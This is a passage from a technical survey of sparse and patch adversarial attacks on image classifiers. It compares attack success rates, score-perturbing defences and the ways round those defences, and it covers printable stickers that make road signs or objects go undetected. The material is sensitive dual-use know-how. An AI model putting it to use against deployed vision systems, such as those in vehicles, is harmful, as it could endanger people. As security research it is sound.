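| 500 | 4,000 | 69.3% | 88.6% | 43.1% | 56.8% |
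| 500 | 10,000 | 94.3% | 97.7% | 74.3% | 86.8% |

BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS is largest when the attacks can change many pixels. With 500 pixels on ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack reached about the same success rate in 4,000 queries as Sparse-RS did in 8,000 (89.8%). With 200 pixels and 10,000 queries, it led by less than 4 percentage points on either network. The Sparse-RS figures look fair, since they are consistent with the median of 6,960 queries that Croce and colleagues reported for 150 pixels on ResNet-50.

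BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS was also small in untargeted attacks. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98.6% of images, compared with 95.4% for Sparse-RS, and the transformer on 92.6%, compared with 92.2%.

Attacks that use the model's scores need far fewer queries than attacks that use only its labels. After 20,000 queries, the median targeted attack on ResNet-50 by SparseEvo, which uses only labels, changed 381 pixels. BruSLeAttack, which uses scores, succeeded in 82.7% of attacks with 200 pixels and 10,000 queries. On the transformer, SparseEvo succeeded in 80% of attacks with 1,003 pixels and 10,000 queries, while BruSLeAttack succeeded in 86.8% with half as many pixels.

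Vo and colleagues used scores to rank SparseEvo's masks by loss on CIFAR-10, but it never found an adversarial image that changed fewer than half of the pixels. Lowering the loss doesn't necessarily shrink the mask. After they also gave it a random-colour image and modified its recombination step, it succeeded on 54.8% of attacks with ten pixels and 500 queries, compared with 68.2% for BruSLeAttack.

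The transformer was clearly harder to fool than ResNet-50 in targeted attacks, especially with 200 pixels. SparseEvo showed no such difference after 20,000 queries, but it could change 1,003 pixels and nearly always succeeded on both networks.

Against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, BruSLeAttack reached the target label on all ten images with 250 pixels and at most 5,000 queries, while Sparse-RS failed on five.

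### Which replacement image works best

In appendix I and a related test, Vo and colleagues compared different replacement images in targeted CIFAR-10 attacks with 500 queries:

| Colours available to the attack | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random corner colour per pixel | 68.2% | 90.2% | 98.5% |
| One colour per pixel, values uniform from 0 to 1 | 55.5% | 83.8% | 96.3% |
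| One colour per pixel, Gaussian values around mid-grey | 41.5% | 72.3% | 91.9% |
| Colours chosen to contrast with the clean image | 70.2% | 90.8% | 97.9% |
| A photograph of the target class | 62.7% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Two random colours per pixel | 60.1% | 78.1% | 91.2% |
| Four random colours per pixel | 57.9% | 78.1% | 95.3% |

The three random images rank in order of how much they change a pixel. If a channel starts at mid-grey, a corner colour changes it by 0.5, a uniform value by 0.25 on average and a Gaussian one by about 0.14. The warplane photograph does worse than random corner colours, so a few scattered pixels don't seem to carry much of what makes a warplane recognisable.

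Contrasting colours help slightly when the attack changes ten or twenty pixels but not when it changes forty. To make them, the attack inverts the clean image, counts how often each channel value occurs and draws x′ with the same frequencies. This matches the inverted image's overall range of colours but doesn't guarantee a large change at any particular pixel.

Vo and colleagues attribute the poor results with two or four colours to the larger search space. This can't be the whole explanation, because four colours did better than two at 40 pixels, and Sparse-RS, which chooses among eight colours, did better than both, with 66.3% at 10 pixels and 98.0% at 40. A more likely problem is that the attack learns only one weight per pixel, even though a pixel that helps in yellow may do nothing in blue.

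### GreedyPixel: more pixels, but harder to see

GreedyPixel ranks the pixels by their gradients on a substitute model and works down the list, without fixing the colours or the number of pixels in advance. At each pixel it tries eight colour changes, one query each, and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. It normally stops as soon as the label changes.

In *GreedyPixel*, the untargeted comparison held BruSLeAttack to 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, with up to 20,000 queries for both attacks:

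| Classifier | BruSLeAttack, success and mean queries | GreedyPixel, success and mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 98.7%, 367 | 100%, 318 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.0%, 913 | 99.9%, 980 |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 98.6%, 1,509 | 100%, 1,620 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 99.3%, 391 | 99.9%, 477 |

At eight queries per pixel, GreedyPixel covers about 122 pixels in 980 queries and about 202 in 1,620. It may leave some of these unchanged, but on many images it can change more than the 50 pixels BruSLeAttack is allowed. Its slightly higher success rates therefore don't show that it searches better. GreedyPixel also needs a substitute model to rank the pixels, although this seems to help only a little. In a separate ResNet-50 test that limited each change to 4/255, the success rate was 60.0% with the substitute's ranking and 54.9% with a random order.

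GreedyPixel's images look cleaner than BruSLeAttack's. Thirty people judged 20 of its 50 ImageNet pictures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 2 of 50 for BruSLeAttack. *GreedyPixel* attributes this to pixel placement, since the attack tends to choose edges and textures, where a stray dot is harder to notice. Early stopping probably helps too, because an easy image may need only a few changed pixels, while BruSLeAttack always uses its full pixel budget.

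GreedyPixel also fooled three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on 83% to 93% of images, compared with 57% to 76% for BruSLeAttack. But GreedyPixel used all 20,000 queries in that test without stopping early. That is enough to try each of the 1,024 pixels twice, so we can learn little about sparse attacks from the result.

### Defences that disturb the returned scores

BruSLeAttack decides whether to keep a change by comparing two scores, so a defender who runs the model as a service can interfere by making the scores unreliable, for example by adding random noise to every submitted image. When allowed to change 100 pixels and make 5,000 queries, BruSLeAttack reduced an undefended ImageNet model to 1.0% accuracy but left a noise-protected one with 42.6%. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks protected a ResNet-50 better, leaving it with 66.4% accuracy, while training against ℓ∞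 attacks left only 11.8%.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, leave the image alone and multiply all the logits by a random positive factor r, drawn afresh for each query. For any two classes a and b, the returned probabilities p′ satisfy

p′_a / p′_b = (p_a / p_b)^r

If class a is ahead, the ratio on the right is above 1 before and after scaling, so the order of the classes and the predicted label stay the same. Scaling changes only the gaps between the probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap between the first two is 0.3, and it becomes 0.59 with r = 2 and 0.14 with r = 0.5.

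They ran BruSLeAttack against a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries:

| Defence | Change in clean accuracy | Attack success, 100 pixels | Attack success, 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% |
| Weaker noise on the input | −0.9 points | 79.9% | 97.5% |
| Stronger noise on the input | −2.1 points | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Noise on the logits | −2.2 points | 82.8% | 93.0% |
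| Noise on internal features | −0.2 points | 70.7% | 88.6% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 46.8% | 73.4% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 37.3% | 60.8% |

Successful attacks against the widest scaling were also quick, averaging 113 queries with 100 pixels and 53 with 300, compared with 425 and 160 on the undefended model. This may be because an attack that doesn't succeed early usually fails. Once a low factor has come up, the search can hardly tell good changes from useless ones. Suppose the attacker reads the margin from the returned logits, the true margin is 2, and the stored reading is 20 because the factor was 10. A proposal that lowers the true margin to 1.5 gives a lower reading only if its own factor is below 13.3, which has a 1.3% chance. A useless proposal has a 1.0% chance of being kept.

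Averaging repeated queries weakens this defence. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, a dense attack. The attack's success rate against the widest scaling was 36.3% with one query per proposal and 73.2% when it averaged 100 queries, though the second test used fewer images. They didn't try averaging with BruSLeAttack.

An attacker might not need to average. The same factor multiplies every logit, so dividing one gap between logits by another cancels it. If the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 1, the margin between the first and second is half the gap between the first and third, whatever the factor. This ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin does, so an attacker who receives the logits could minimise the ratio instead. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns scaled logits but don't test this attack.

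Scaling also has no effect on label-only attacks, as they acknowledge. The weaker of the label-only SparseEvo's two untargeted results on ResNet-50 is 72% with about 250 pixels. BruSLeAttack achieved 60.8% with 300 pixels against the widest scaling, so an attacker facing this defence may do better to ignore the scores.

The downside for ordinary users is that confidence scores become less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

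Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, object that attackers can average out randomness, so their defence always returns the same scores for the same image. It alters the probabilities so that changes that seem to lower the margin tend not to lower the true margin. It also preserves the top label and limits the total distortion.

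Deterministic defences can have weaknesses too. AAA, an earlier one, makes the loss appear to rise and fall in waves, which traps an attacker who accepts only improvements. Dashtbani and colleagues got past it by reversing the direction of the search after every ten failed steps. This raised Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%.

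## Strokes, groups and multiple pieces: masks between scattered pixels and a patch

BruSLeAttack can change pixels anywhere in the image, while a patch attack has to keep its changes inside one square. Between these two, an attacker can change a few small connected pieces. Some attacks build these pieces from fixed shapes, such as short lines. Others allow any pixel to change but penalise changes less when they lie close together.

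### How grouping shrinks the number of masks

Suppose an attacker changes 400 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. The number of possible masks depends on how the attacker has to group them:

| Arrangement of the 400 pixels | Possible masks |
|---|---|
| 400 separate pixels | 10^1,010.7 |
| 100 squares of 2 × 2 | 10^311.6 |
| 16 squares of 5 × 5 | 10^61.6 |
| 4 squares of 10 × 10 | 10^17.3 |
| 1 square of 20 × 20 | 10^4.6 |

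A 10 × 10 square, for example, has 215² = 46,225 possible positions, which gives 46,225⁴/24 ≈ 1.9 × 10^17 ways to place four of them. (The counts include some arrangements in which squares overlap. Leaving these out would lower each exponent by less than 0.5.)

Much of this reduction comes from fixing the shape of the pieces. If the mask is a single connected piece that can take any shape, the number of possible masks is still huge. Even a line of 400 pixels that moves one pixel right or up at each step can take 2^399 shapes (about 10^120), and nearly all of them fit in the image.

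### From scratches to strokes

The first attacks of this kind drew scratches. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) found that curved scratches fooled classifiers more often than straight ones, and that more scratches raised the success rate. Giulivi, Jere and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Scratches*, describe a scratch by nine numbers, six for the coordinates of three points and three for the colour. The points define a Bézier curve:

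B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2t(1 − t) P₁ + t² P₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The curve starts at P₀, ends at P₂ and bends towards P₁. With the points (0, 0), (10, 20) and (20, 0), its middle lies at (10, 10). If the coordinates are whole numbers and the colour is one of the eight corner colours, an attacker can draw at most 50,176³ × 8 ≈ 10^15 scratches. Fifty scattered pixels in the same colours allow 10^215.7 combinations.

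STROKE, the 2026 attack by Gupta and colleagues, replaces the curves with narrow rotated rectangles. Each stroke has a centre (x_c, y_c), an angle θ, a length ℓ, a width w and one colour. A pixel at (u, v) belongs to the stroke if

|(u − x_c) cos θ + (v − y_c) sin θ| ≤ ℓ/2 and |(v − y_c) cos θ − (u − x_c) sin θ| ≤ w/2

The first expression is the distance from the centre along the stroke, and the second is the distance across it. For example, a stroke of length 6 and width 2 is centred at (10, 10) and turned by 30°. The pixel (12, 11) lies 2.2 along and 0.1 across, so it takes the stroke's colour. The pixel (11, 13) lies 2.4 along but 2.1 across, so it keeps its original colour. The full mask is the union of all the strokes. Where strokes overlap, the later one covers the earlier one.

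The attacker fixes each stroke's length and width in advance, which leaves six numbers per stroke to search. In untargeted attacks at the 1% setting, strokes are 24 pixels long and one pixel wide, so 21 of them cover about 1% of the image (502 pixels). The attacker then searches over 126 numbers, compared with 2,510 for 502 separate pixels at five numbers each. Targeted attacks use strokes six pixels long, so the same area takes 84 strokes and 504 numbers.

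### Adding and refining strokes

STROKE is a score-based attack with two phases. In the first, it repeatedly tries 25 random strokes and adds the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, or the target class the highest. It adds this stroke even if the image becomes less adversarial than before. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attack removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements and keeps the best if it works better than the old one.

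The second phase helps most when the area is small. In an untargeted test on ResNet-50 with strokes of 18 × 2 pixels, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at the 2% setting.

However, these percentages do not limit the area changed in any one image. The first phase ends when a batch's average coverage reaches the threshold, and that average includes images already fooled. Suppose the attack fools nine of the ten images in a batch with five strokes each, which cover 0.24% of the image. The tenth can then collect strokes until they cover almost 8%, unless a separate limit on the number of strokes stops it first. Gupta and colleagues therefore call the settings "nominal". Patch-RS, by contrast, uses the same patch size for every image.

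### Strokes, irregular pieces and square patches

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches for the number, shape, position and content of its patches. The attack first uses differential evolution to choose the mask and its content together, then improves the content with a second evolutionary method. A merging step joins nearby regions into contiguous, irregular pieces.

The table shows success rates and mean queries at the 1% setting, with up to 10,000 queries. Failed attacks count as 10,000.

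| Network and goal | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 92.8%, 1,469 | 90.0%, 1,518 | 88.2%, 1,990 |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 100%, 231 | 94.6%, 1,310 | 92.4%, 1,562 |
| ViT-B/16, untargeted | 95.8%, 1,106 | 88.4%, 1,652 | 86.2%, 2,175 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 31.8%, 8,183 | 38.4%, 8,239 | 10.8%, 9,359 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 71.8%, 5,255 | 27.6%, 8,893 | 16.6%, 9,073 |
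| ViT-B/16, targeted | 69.6%, 6,086 | 30.6%, 8,553 | 9.2%, 9,456 |

Both multi-piece attacks beat the single square in every row, by a wide margin in targeted attacks. STROKE's lead over IMPACT is less certain, because the figures for IMPACT and Patch-RS come from the IMPACT paper and the area rules differ. On VGG-16, for example, STROKE has a perfect score with an average of 231 queries, which means about ten strokes, or 0.5% of the image. If all 500 images ran as one batch, the average coverage never reached the 1% threshold, so the threshold did not limit coverage on the harder images.

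Gupta and colleagues also reran all three attacks on the same hardware and images, as untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting. STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images with a mean of 796 queries, and IMPACT on 95.8% with 839. Running times differed much more, at 0.22 seconds per image for STROKE, 0.77 for Patch-RS and 22.53 for IMPACT.

The STROKE paper doesn't compare its attack with BruSLeAttack or the scattered version of Sparse-RS. In the previous section's targeted tests with 500 pixels (1.0% of the image) and 10,000 queries, both had higher success rates than STROKE has at the 1% setting. BruSLeAttack's lead is 66 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 17 on ViT-B/16. These are separate experiments, perhaps with different trained versions of the networks, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, having fewer masks to search evidently doesn't make up for the adversarial images that grouping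 pixels rules out.

Circles work almost as well as strokes. At the 2% setting, circles with about the same area as an 18 × 2 stroke fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of images, compared with 99.4% for strokes. On ViT-B/16, circles succeeded on 96.6% and strokes on 96.8%, and the circles needed fewer queries. Colour also has some effect, since random colours worked on 98.4% of ResNet-50 images and plain white on 95.2%. Gupta and colleagues sample each colour value uniformly. Using only the corner colours worked better for scattered pixels in BruSLeAttack, so it might improve this attack too.

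Adversarial training against dense changes gave no protection against STROKE. At the 2% setting, STROKE fooled two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on every image. It needed a mean of 381 queries for one and 243 for the other, fewer than for the ordinary ResNet-50. It succeeded on 55.2% of images against PatchGuard, a defence against patches.

Giulivi and colleagues consider an attack physically usable only if its changes stay on the target object and within one small connected region. Twenty-one strokes spread over a picture fail the second condition. When Gupta and colleagues photographed adversarial images with a phone from 20 cm, STROKE's success rate dropped from 99% to 46%, and IMPACT's dropped from 85% to 52%.

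### Penalising groups instead of pixels

White-box attackers can encourage grouping without choosing a shape. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced this idea with an attack called StrAttack. A window slides over the image, and the pixels inside it at each stop form a group. With δ_g for the changes in group g, the attack minimises

classification loss + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_g ‖δ_g‖₂

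The last term is the group lasso, a penalty from statistics that tends to set whole groups to zero. The attack optimises it with ADMM. One step multiplies each group by 1 − τ/(ρ‖δ_g‖₂), where ρ is a constant of the method, or by zero if that number is negative. If τ/ρ = 0.5, a group with norm 2 shrinks to norm 1.5, and a group with norm 0.4 becomes zero.

In targeted ImageNet attacks with random target classes, StrAttack always succeeded and changed an average of 52,328 of about 268,000 channel values. The dense C&W attack, which minimises the perturbation's ℓ2 size, changed 263,140. StrAttack's perturbations are therefore sparse only compared with those of a dense attack. Xu and colleagues say that StrAttack adds no pixel-level distortion, but its largest change on ImageNet was 2.5 times that of C&W.

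The group lasso penalty still depends on how large the changes are. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) instead penalises the number of groups that contain any change. This is ℓ0 applied to groups, and like ℓ0 on pixels, it is hard to optimise with gradient methods because the count only changes in jumps.

### The smooth group count in ATOS

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the count with a smooth function. Their attack, ATOS, uses the overlapping smoothed ℓ0 function:

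Σ_g (1 − exp(−‖δ_g‖₂² / 2σ²))

An unchanged group adds 0 to the sum, while a group whose changes are large compared with σ adds almost 1, however many of its pixels change. As σ approaches zero, the sum approaches the number of changed groups.

Take a grey image of 6 × 6 pixels and a 2 × 2 window that moves one pixel at a time, which gives 25 overlapping groups. Four pixels change by 0.5 each, either as a block or far apart:

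| | Block | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Changed pixels, row by row | 000000, 000000, 001100, 001100, 000000, 000000 | 000000, 010010, 000000, 000000, 010010, 000000 |
| Ordinary ℓ0 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty at σ = 2 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Penalty at σ = 0.5 | 4.97 | 6.30 |
| Penalty at σ = 0.1 | 9.00 | 16.00 |

Each of the four scattered pixels lies in four windows that contain no other changed pixel, so together they touch 16 windows. The block touches only nine, because its pixels share some of them. With a large σ, the penalty is nearly the same for both masks, and the block's advantage grows as σ shrinks.

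The gradient has the same effect. All four windows containing a small isolated change push it towards zero. A window that already contains a large change hardly pushes on small changes to its other pixels, so a pixel surrounded by large changes can change with almost no penalty.

ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the penalty convex, and normally halves it after every 200 gradient steps. At the end it rounds the image to 8-bit values, which turns tiny leftover changes into exact zeros. If the rounded image doesn't fool the network, the attack gives the classification loss more weight and starts again.

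ATOS can also treat each pixel as its own group, which allows a comparison of the same method with and without grouping. The table gives the average number of changed pixels, with the number of 8 × 8 windows they touch in brackets. GSE is an earlier group-sparse attack, and the hardest target is the class that the network scores lowest.

| Network and goal | ATOS, separate pixels | ATOS, groups | GSE |
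|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | 6 | 15 (146) | 29 (150) |
| CIFAR-10 network, hardest target | 16 | 52 (259) | 75 (267) |
| ResNet-152, untargeted | 98 | 666 (998) | 558 (1,392) |
| ResNet-152, hardest target | 396 | 1,957 (2,261) | 2,953 (5,830) |
| ViT-S/16, untargeted | 211 | 860 (860) | 374 (1,107) |
| ViT-S/16, hardest target | 501 | 2,644 (2,644) | 2,325 (5,113) |

Grouping makes ATOS change 2.5 to 6.8 times as many pixels. The group attack changes fewer pixels than GSE in only three of the six rows, although Heshmati and colleagues say it changes the fewest in most cases. ATOS fooled the network on every image and GSE on at least 98.4%. These rates are high partly because the researchers loosened each attack's settings for images on which it first failed.

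The window counts for the vision transformer look wrong because they equal the pixel counts. A solid square of 29 × 29 = 841 pixels touches 36² = 1,296 windows unless it lies near the edge of the image. One of the two columns probably contains a copying error, so ATOS's lead in window count on that network is doubtful.

### Do grouped changes show what a model relies on?

Group-sparse perturbations often look meaningful. When StrAttack turned a handwritten 4 into a 3, the largest changes lay where a 3 has its strokes. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing perturbations with maps of the pixels that matter to the network. Their interpretability score is

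‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

where B is 1 on the pixels that the map marks as important and 0 elsewhere. With class activation maps, which highlight the regions that support a given class, StrAttack scored 0.77 on 500 ImageNet examples and C&W scored 0.65. Heshmati and colleagues report higher scores for ATOS than for StrAttack, using a map based on gradients.

The score uses ℓ2 norms, so its square gives the share of squared change inside the marked region, which is 59% for StrAttack and 42% for C&W. If the map marked 42% of the pixels, a perturbation spread evenly over the whole image would also score 0.65, as C&W does, so the score needs to be compared with those of random perturbations. Gradient-based maps also use the same derivatives that a white-box attack follows, so some agreement between the map and the attack is built in.

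The evidence from pictures is even weaker. Gupta and colleagues show that the network's class activation map often moves away from the object after an attack. But the map after the attack shows which regions support the new, wrong class, so it could move even if the network still responded to the object. Heshmati and colleagues attacked two adversarially robust networks and argue that the attacks replace features of the original class with features of the new one. They illustrate this with two photographs, one of which, with "snail" as the new label, changed differently on each network.

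These tests show that new content in a region can change the label, but not that the network relied on that region when it classified the clean image. A patch on empty background can also change the label. The penalty groups changes together regardless of what the network relies on, so a compact perturbation isn't by itself evidence that the network relied on the region. A more direct test would cover the region with neutral content and compare the effect with that of covering random regions of the same size.

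The region an attack finds is not necessarily the smallest one that works. Xu and colleagues describe StrAttack's regions as "minimally sufficient", but a later comparison on ResNet-152 tested StrAttack and ATOS with both also keeping their changes faint. In untargeted attacks, StrAttack changed an average of 9,324 pixels, compared with 1,342 for ATOS.

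## The adversarial patch: one movable region with free content

Brown and colleagues introduced the universal targeted patch, which the Sparse-RS tests also used, in 2017. They aimed to make a sticker that would work in any scene. The pixels it covers depend on the camera and on where someone places the sticker, so the attacker doesn't control the mask and can search only over the patch's content.

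### Training one patch for many scenes

Let p be the patch, l its position and t a transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size. Write p_lt for the transformed patch on an image-sized grid and m_lt for the mask of the pixels it covers. The composition rule becomes

x̃ = (1 − m_lt) ⊙ x + m_lt ⊙ p_lt

and the attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

E [ log P(ŷ | x̃) ]

where ŷ is the target class and E is the average over random images, positions and transformations. Brown and colleagues adapted this method, Expectation over Transformation, from Athalye and co-authors, who had used it to 3D-print objects that networks misclassify from many angles.

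In each training step, the attacker pastes the current patch into several images at random positions, angles and sizes. The attacker then computes the gradient of the log-probability in each image, maps it back through the rotation and scaling to the patch's pixels, and averages the results. Averaging mostly cancels out patterns that help only at one position in one image.

The logarithm makes training favour patches that work moderately well everywhere. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in half the placements and 0.01 in the other half, while a second patch gives it 0.3 in all of them. The average log-probabilities are −2.36 and −1.20, so training favours the second patch. That patch may still fool the classifier on fewer images, if some other class usually scores above 0.3.

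A per-image sparse attack optimises the mask and the colours for one image. For any given mask, the best patch for that image is at least as effective as a universal patch, since the attacker could always use the universal one. A universal patch therefore tends to need more area, and the Sparse-RS tests used larger patches for universal attacks than for per-image ones.

### How well the first patches worked

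Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet networks at once (Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and other patches on single networks. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the networks and attacked the fifth. They tested each patch size on 400 images, placing the patch at random. The trained patches worked far better than the control, an ordinary picture of a toaster.

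The paper shows its success rates only as curves. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) puts the paper's white-box success rate at about 90% for a patch that covers 10% of the image, and says that a disguised patch needs to cover about 35%. Ten per cent of a 224 × 224 image is about 5,000 pixels, a hundred times as many as in the 50-pixel attacks, though those did not have to work on every image. All five networks date from 2016 or earlier, so the rates describe the models of that time.

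In the best-known demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it classified the image as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which presents a provable defence, credits this work with showing that an attacker can print a patch and attach it to an object. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later used the same method, training patches on several networks, to build a set for testing other models.

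### LaVAN: a small patch away from the object

In LaVAN (localized and visible adversarial noise), Karmon and colleagues studied how small an effective patch could be if it did not cover the main object. They did not try to print the patch. It measures 42 × 42 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, or about 2% of the area. The attack raises the logit of the target class and lowers the logit of whichever class currently ranks highest.

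Karmon and colleagues first made patches for one corner of one image. If a patch shifted by even a single pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. Moving a patch to another image also failed, unless a border of the original image moved with it. The researchers then trained new patches on 100 images with random positions, as Brown and colleagues had done, and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 other images.

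| Patch on Inception-v3 | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class ranked first | Original class no longer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position, unlimited values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Any image, unlimited values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Any image, valid colours | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the last row describes an attack on real image files. The other two allow pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, which no image file can store. (The first row is also uncertain, because the paper gives the number of trials as both 100 and 110 and elsewhere counts 75 successes in 100.)

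Success depended heavily on the target class. For most image classes, patches for "baseball" worked on more than 90% of the images, while patches for "volcano" mostly worked on less than 25%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a local texture more easily than the overall shape of a scene. Almost no patch worked well on pictures of academic gowns, and even "baseball" worked on only 18% of them.

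The two groups disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues believe that a classifier must pick the most noticeable item in an image and that the patch is more noticeable than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by following gradients over the whole image until the network stopped predicting the patch's class. They found at least as much gradient activity outside the patch as inside it, and in some images hardly any inside. If they mean total activity, an even split would still give the patch about fifty times as much per pixel, because it covers only 2% of the image. The images with hardly any activity inside the patch are stronger evidence against Brown and colleagues' explanation. But gradients show which pixels would change the prediction if altered, and these need not be the pixels that produced it.

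### Patches with copied content

An attacker can compute a patch's content from gradients or cut it out of another picture, which then serves as a kind of replacement image. A copied patch can come from anywhere in that picture and go anywhere in the attacked image, whereas in SparseEvo a pixel can take its colour only from the same position in x′.

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, take the content from a dictionary of textures, with 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They build it with VGG-19 in four steps:

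1. Pass training images of a class through the network and record Gram matrices from four layers.
2. Mask out the parts of each image that matter little to the class, using a class activation map.
3. Group the resulting descriptions of each class into 30 clusters.
4. For each cluster centre, start from random noise and adjust an image until its Gram matrices match.

The entry of a Gram matrix for two feature maps F_a and F_b is

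G_ab = Σ_i F_a(i) F_b(i)

where i runs over all positions. Rearranging the positions in the same way in both maps leaves the sum unchanged, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. The dictionary therefore contains the fur of a leopard without the shape of one.

During the attack, each patch is described by five whole numbers: two for its position in the image, one for the choice of texture, and two for where to crop that texture. A patch that covers 4% of a 224 × 224 image is about 45 pixels wide. If the 30 textures are also 224 × 224, there are 180² × 30 × 180², or about 3 × 10^10, possible patches. There would be about 10^14,635 if each pixel in the patch could take any colour at 8 bits per channel.

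A small network, trained by reinforcement learning on the target's class scores, picks the five numbers. If one patch isn't enough, the attack trains another network to add the next. These are the targeted results on ResNet-50, with up to 50,000 queries per image:

| Content | Target class reached | Mean area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three grey rectangles, random search | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
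| Rectangles of one colour each | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Up to ten textured squares of 2% | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| Up to ten textured squares of 4% | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| Up to ten textured squares of 10% | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a plain rectangle can hide information but adds none. In untargeted attacks, where hiding the object may be enough, coloured rectangles fooled the same network on every image by covering 5.4% of the area. Textured squares needed 3.1% of the area and about a tenth of the queries.

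They expected more resistance from a network trained on images with randomly altered textures, which should rely on shape instead. The network was just as easy to fool: targeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time with patches covering 10.3% of the image area. Either the training left the network sensitive to texture, or the patches work for some other reason.

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) paste pieces of natural images into other images to find out what a network confuses. A person can understand a finding such as "a cat on an envelope makes the network predict 'carton'", whereas an optimised patch may fool a network without revealing why. Their method, SNAFUE, first makes ten synthetic patches that shift the network's classification from a source class towards a target class. It then compares the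 network's internal response to these patches with its responses to 265,457 natural images and selects the 300 most similar, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class. It pastes these into 50 images of the source class at random positions and keeps the ten that work best.

Casper and colleagues knew of nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet networks and reproduced all of them. They then attacked a ResNet-18 on 5,000 pairs of classes that it tends to confuse. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% worked on at least half of the images. Pieces cut from pictures of the target class did better, at 10.4%, but little can be learned from them because they actually put the target class in the picture, as the cut-outs in *Copy and Paste* do.

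Unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to get ten kinds of clothing classified as ten traffic-related classes, partly because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the images, although 54% worked on at least one image.

The patches cover 100 × 100 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, or 15% of its area, so they often hide part of the object. The success rates subtract the errors the network makes without a patch, but not the errors a blank patch of the same size would cause. For similar classes, covering a distinguishing feature might explain some of the successes.

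### Masks tied to an object

An attacker can disguise a particular object by attaching the patch to it. Eykholt, Evtimov and co-authors put stickers on stop signs and also printed a poster to cover the whole sign. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports high success rates for these targeted attacks on road-sign classifiers under varied outdoor conditions.

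The attacker designs the mask for such stickers on a flat picture of the sign. In each photograph, the sign and the mask undergo the same change of perspective, so the patch always covers the same part of the sign. The attacker still has to allow for different distances and angles. Other attackers have fixed the mask to a face, with printed glasses made for one wearer, or to the camera. Zolfi and co-authors put a translucent sticker on the lens to hide stop signs. Some of the scene shows through the sticker, so its mask has entries between 0 and 1.

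A pixel budget means little for an object in the street. If the camera moves twice as far away, the same sticker covers a quarter as many pixels. The attacker's real limits are the size of the sheet, the colours a printer can produce, and the range of light and viewpoints in which the patch has to work. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, include the printing limits in the quantity they minimise:

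highest objectness + 0.01 × non-printability + 2.5 × total variation

The target is an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. The non-printability score penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, although both have two black and two white pixels. The random corner colours that suited scattered-pixel attacks would score badly here.

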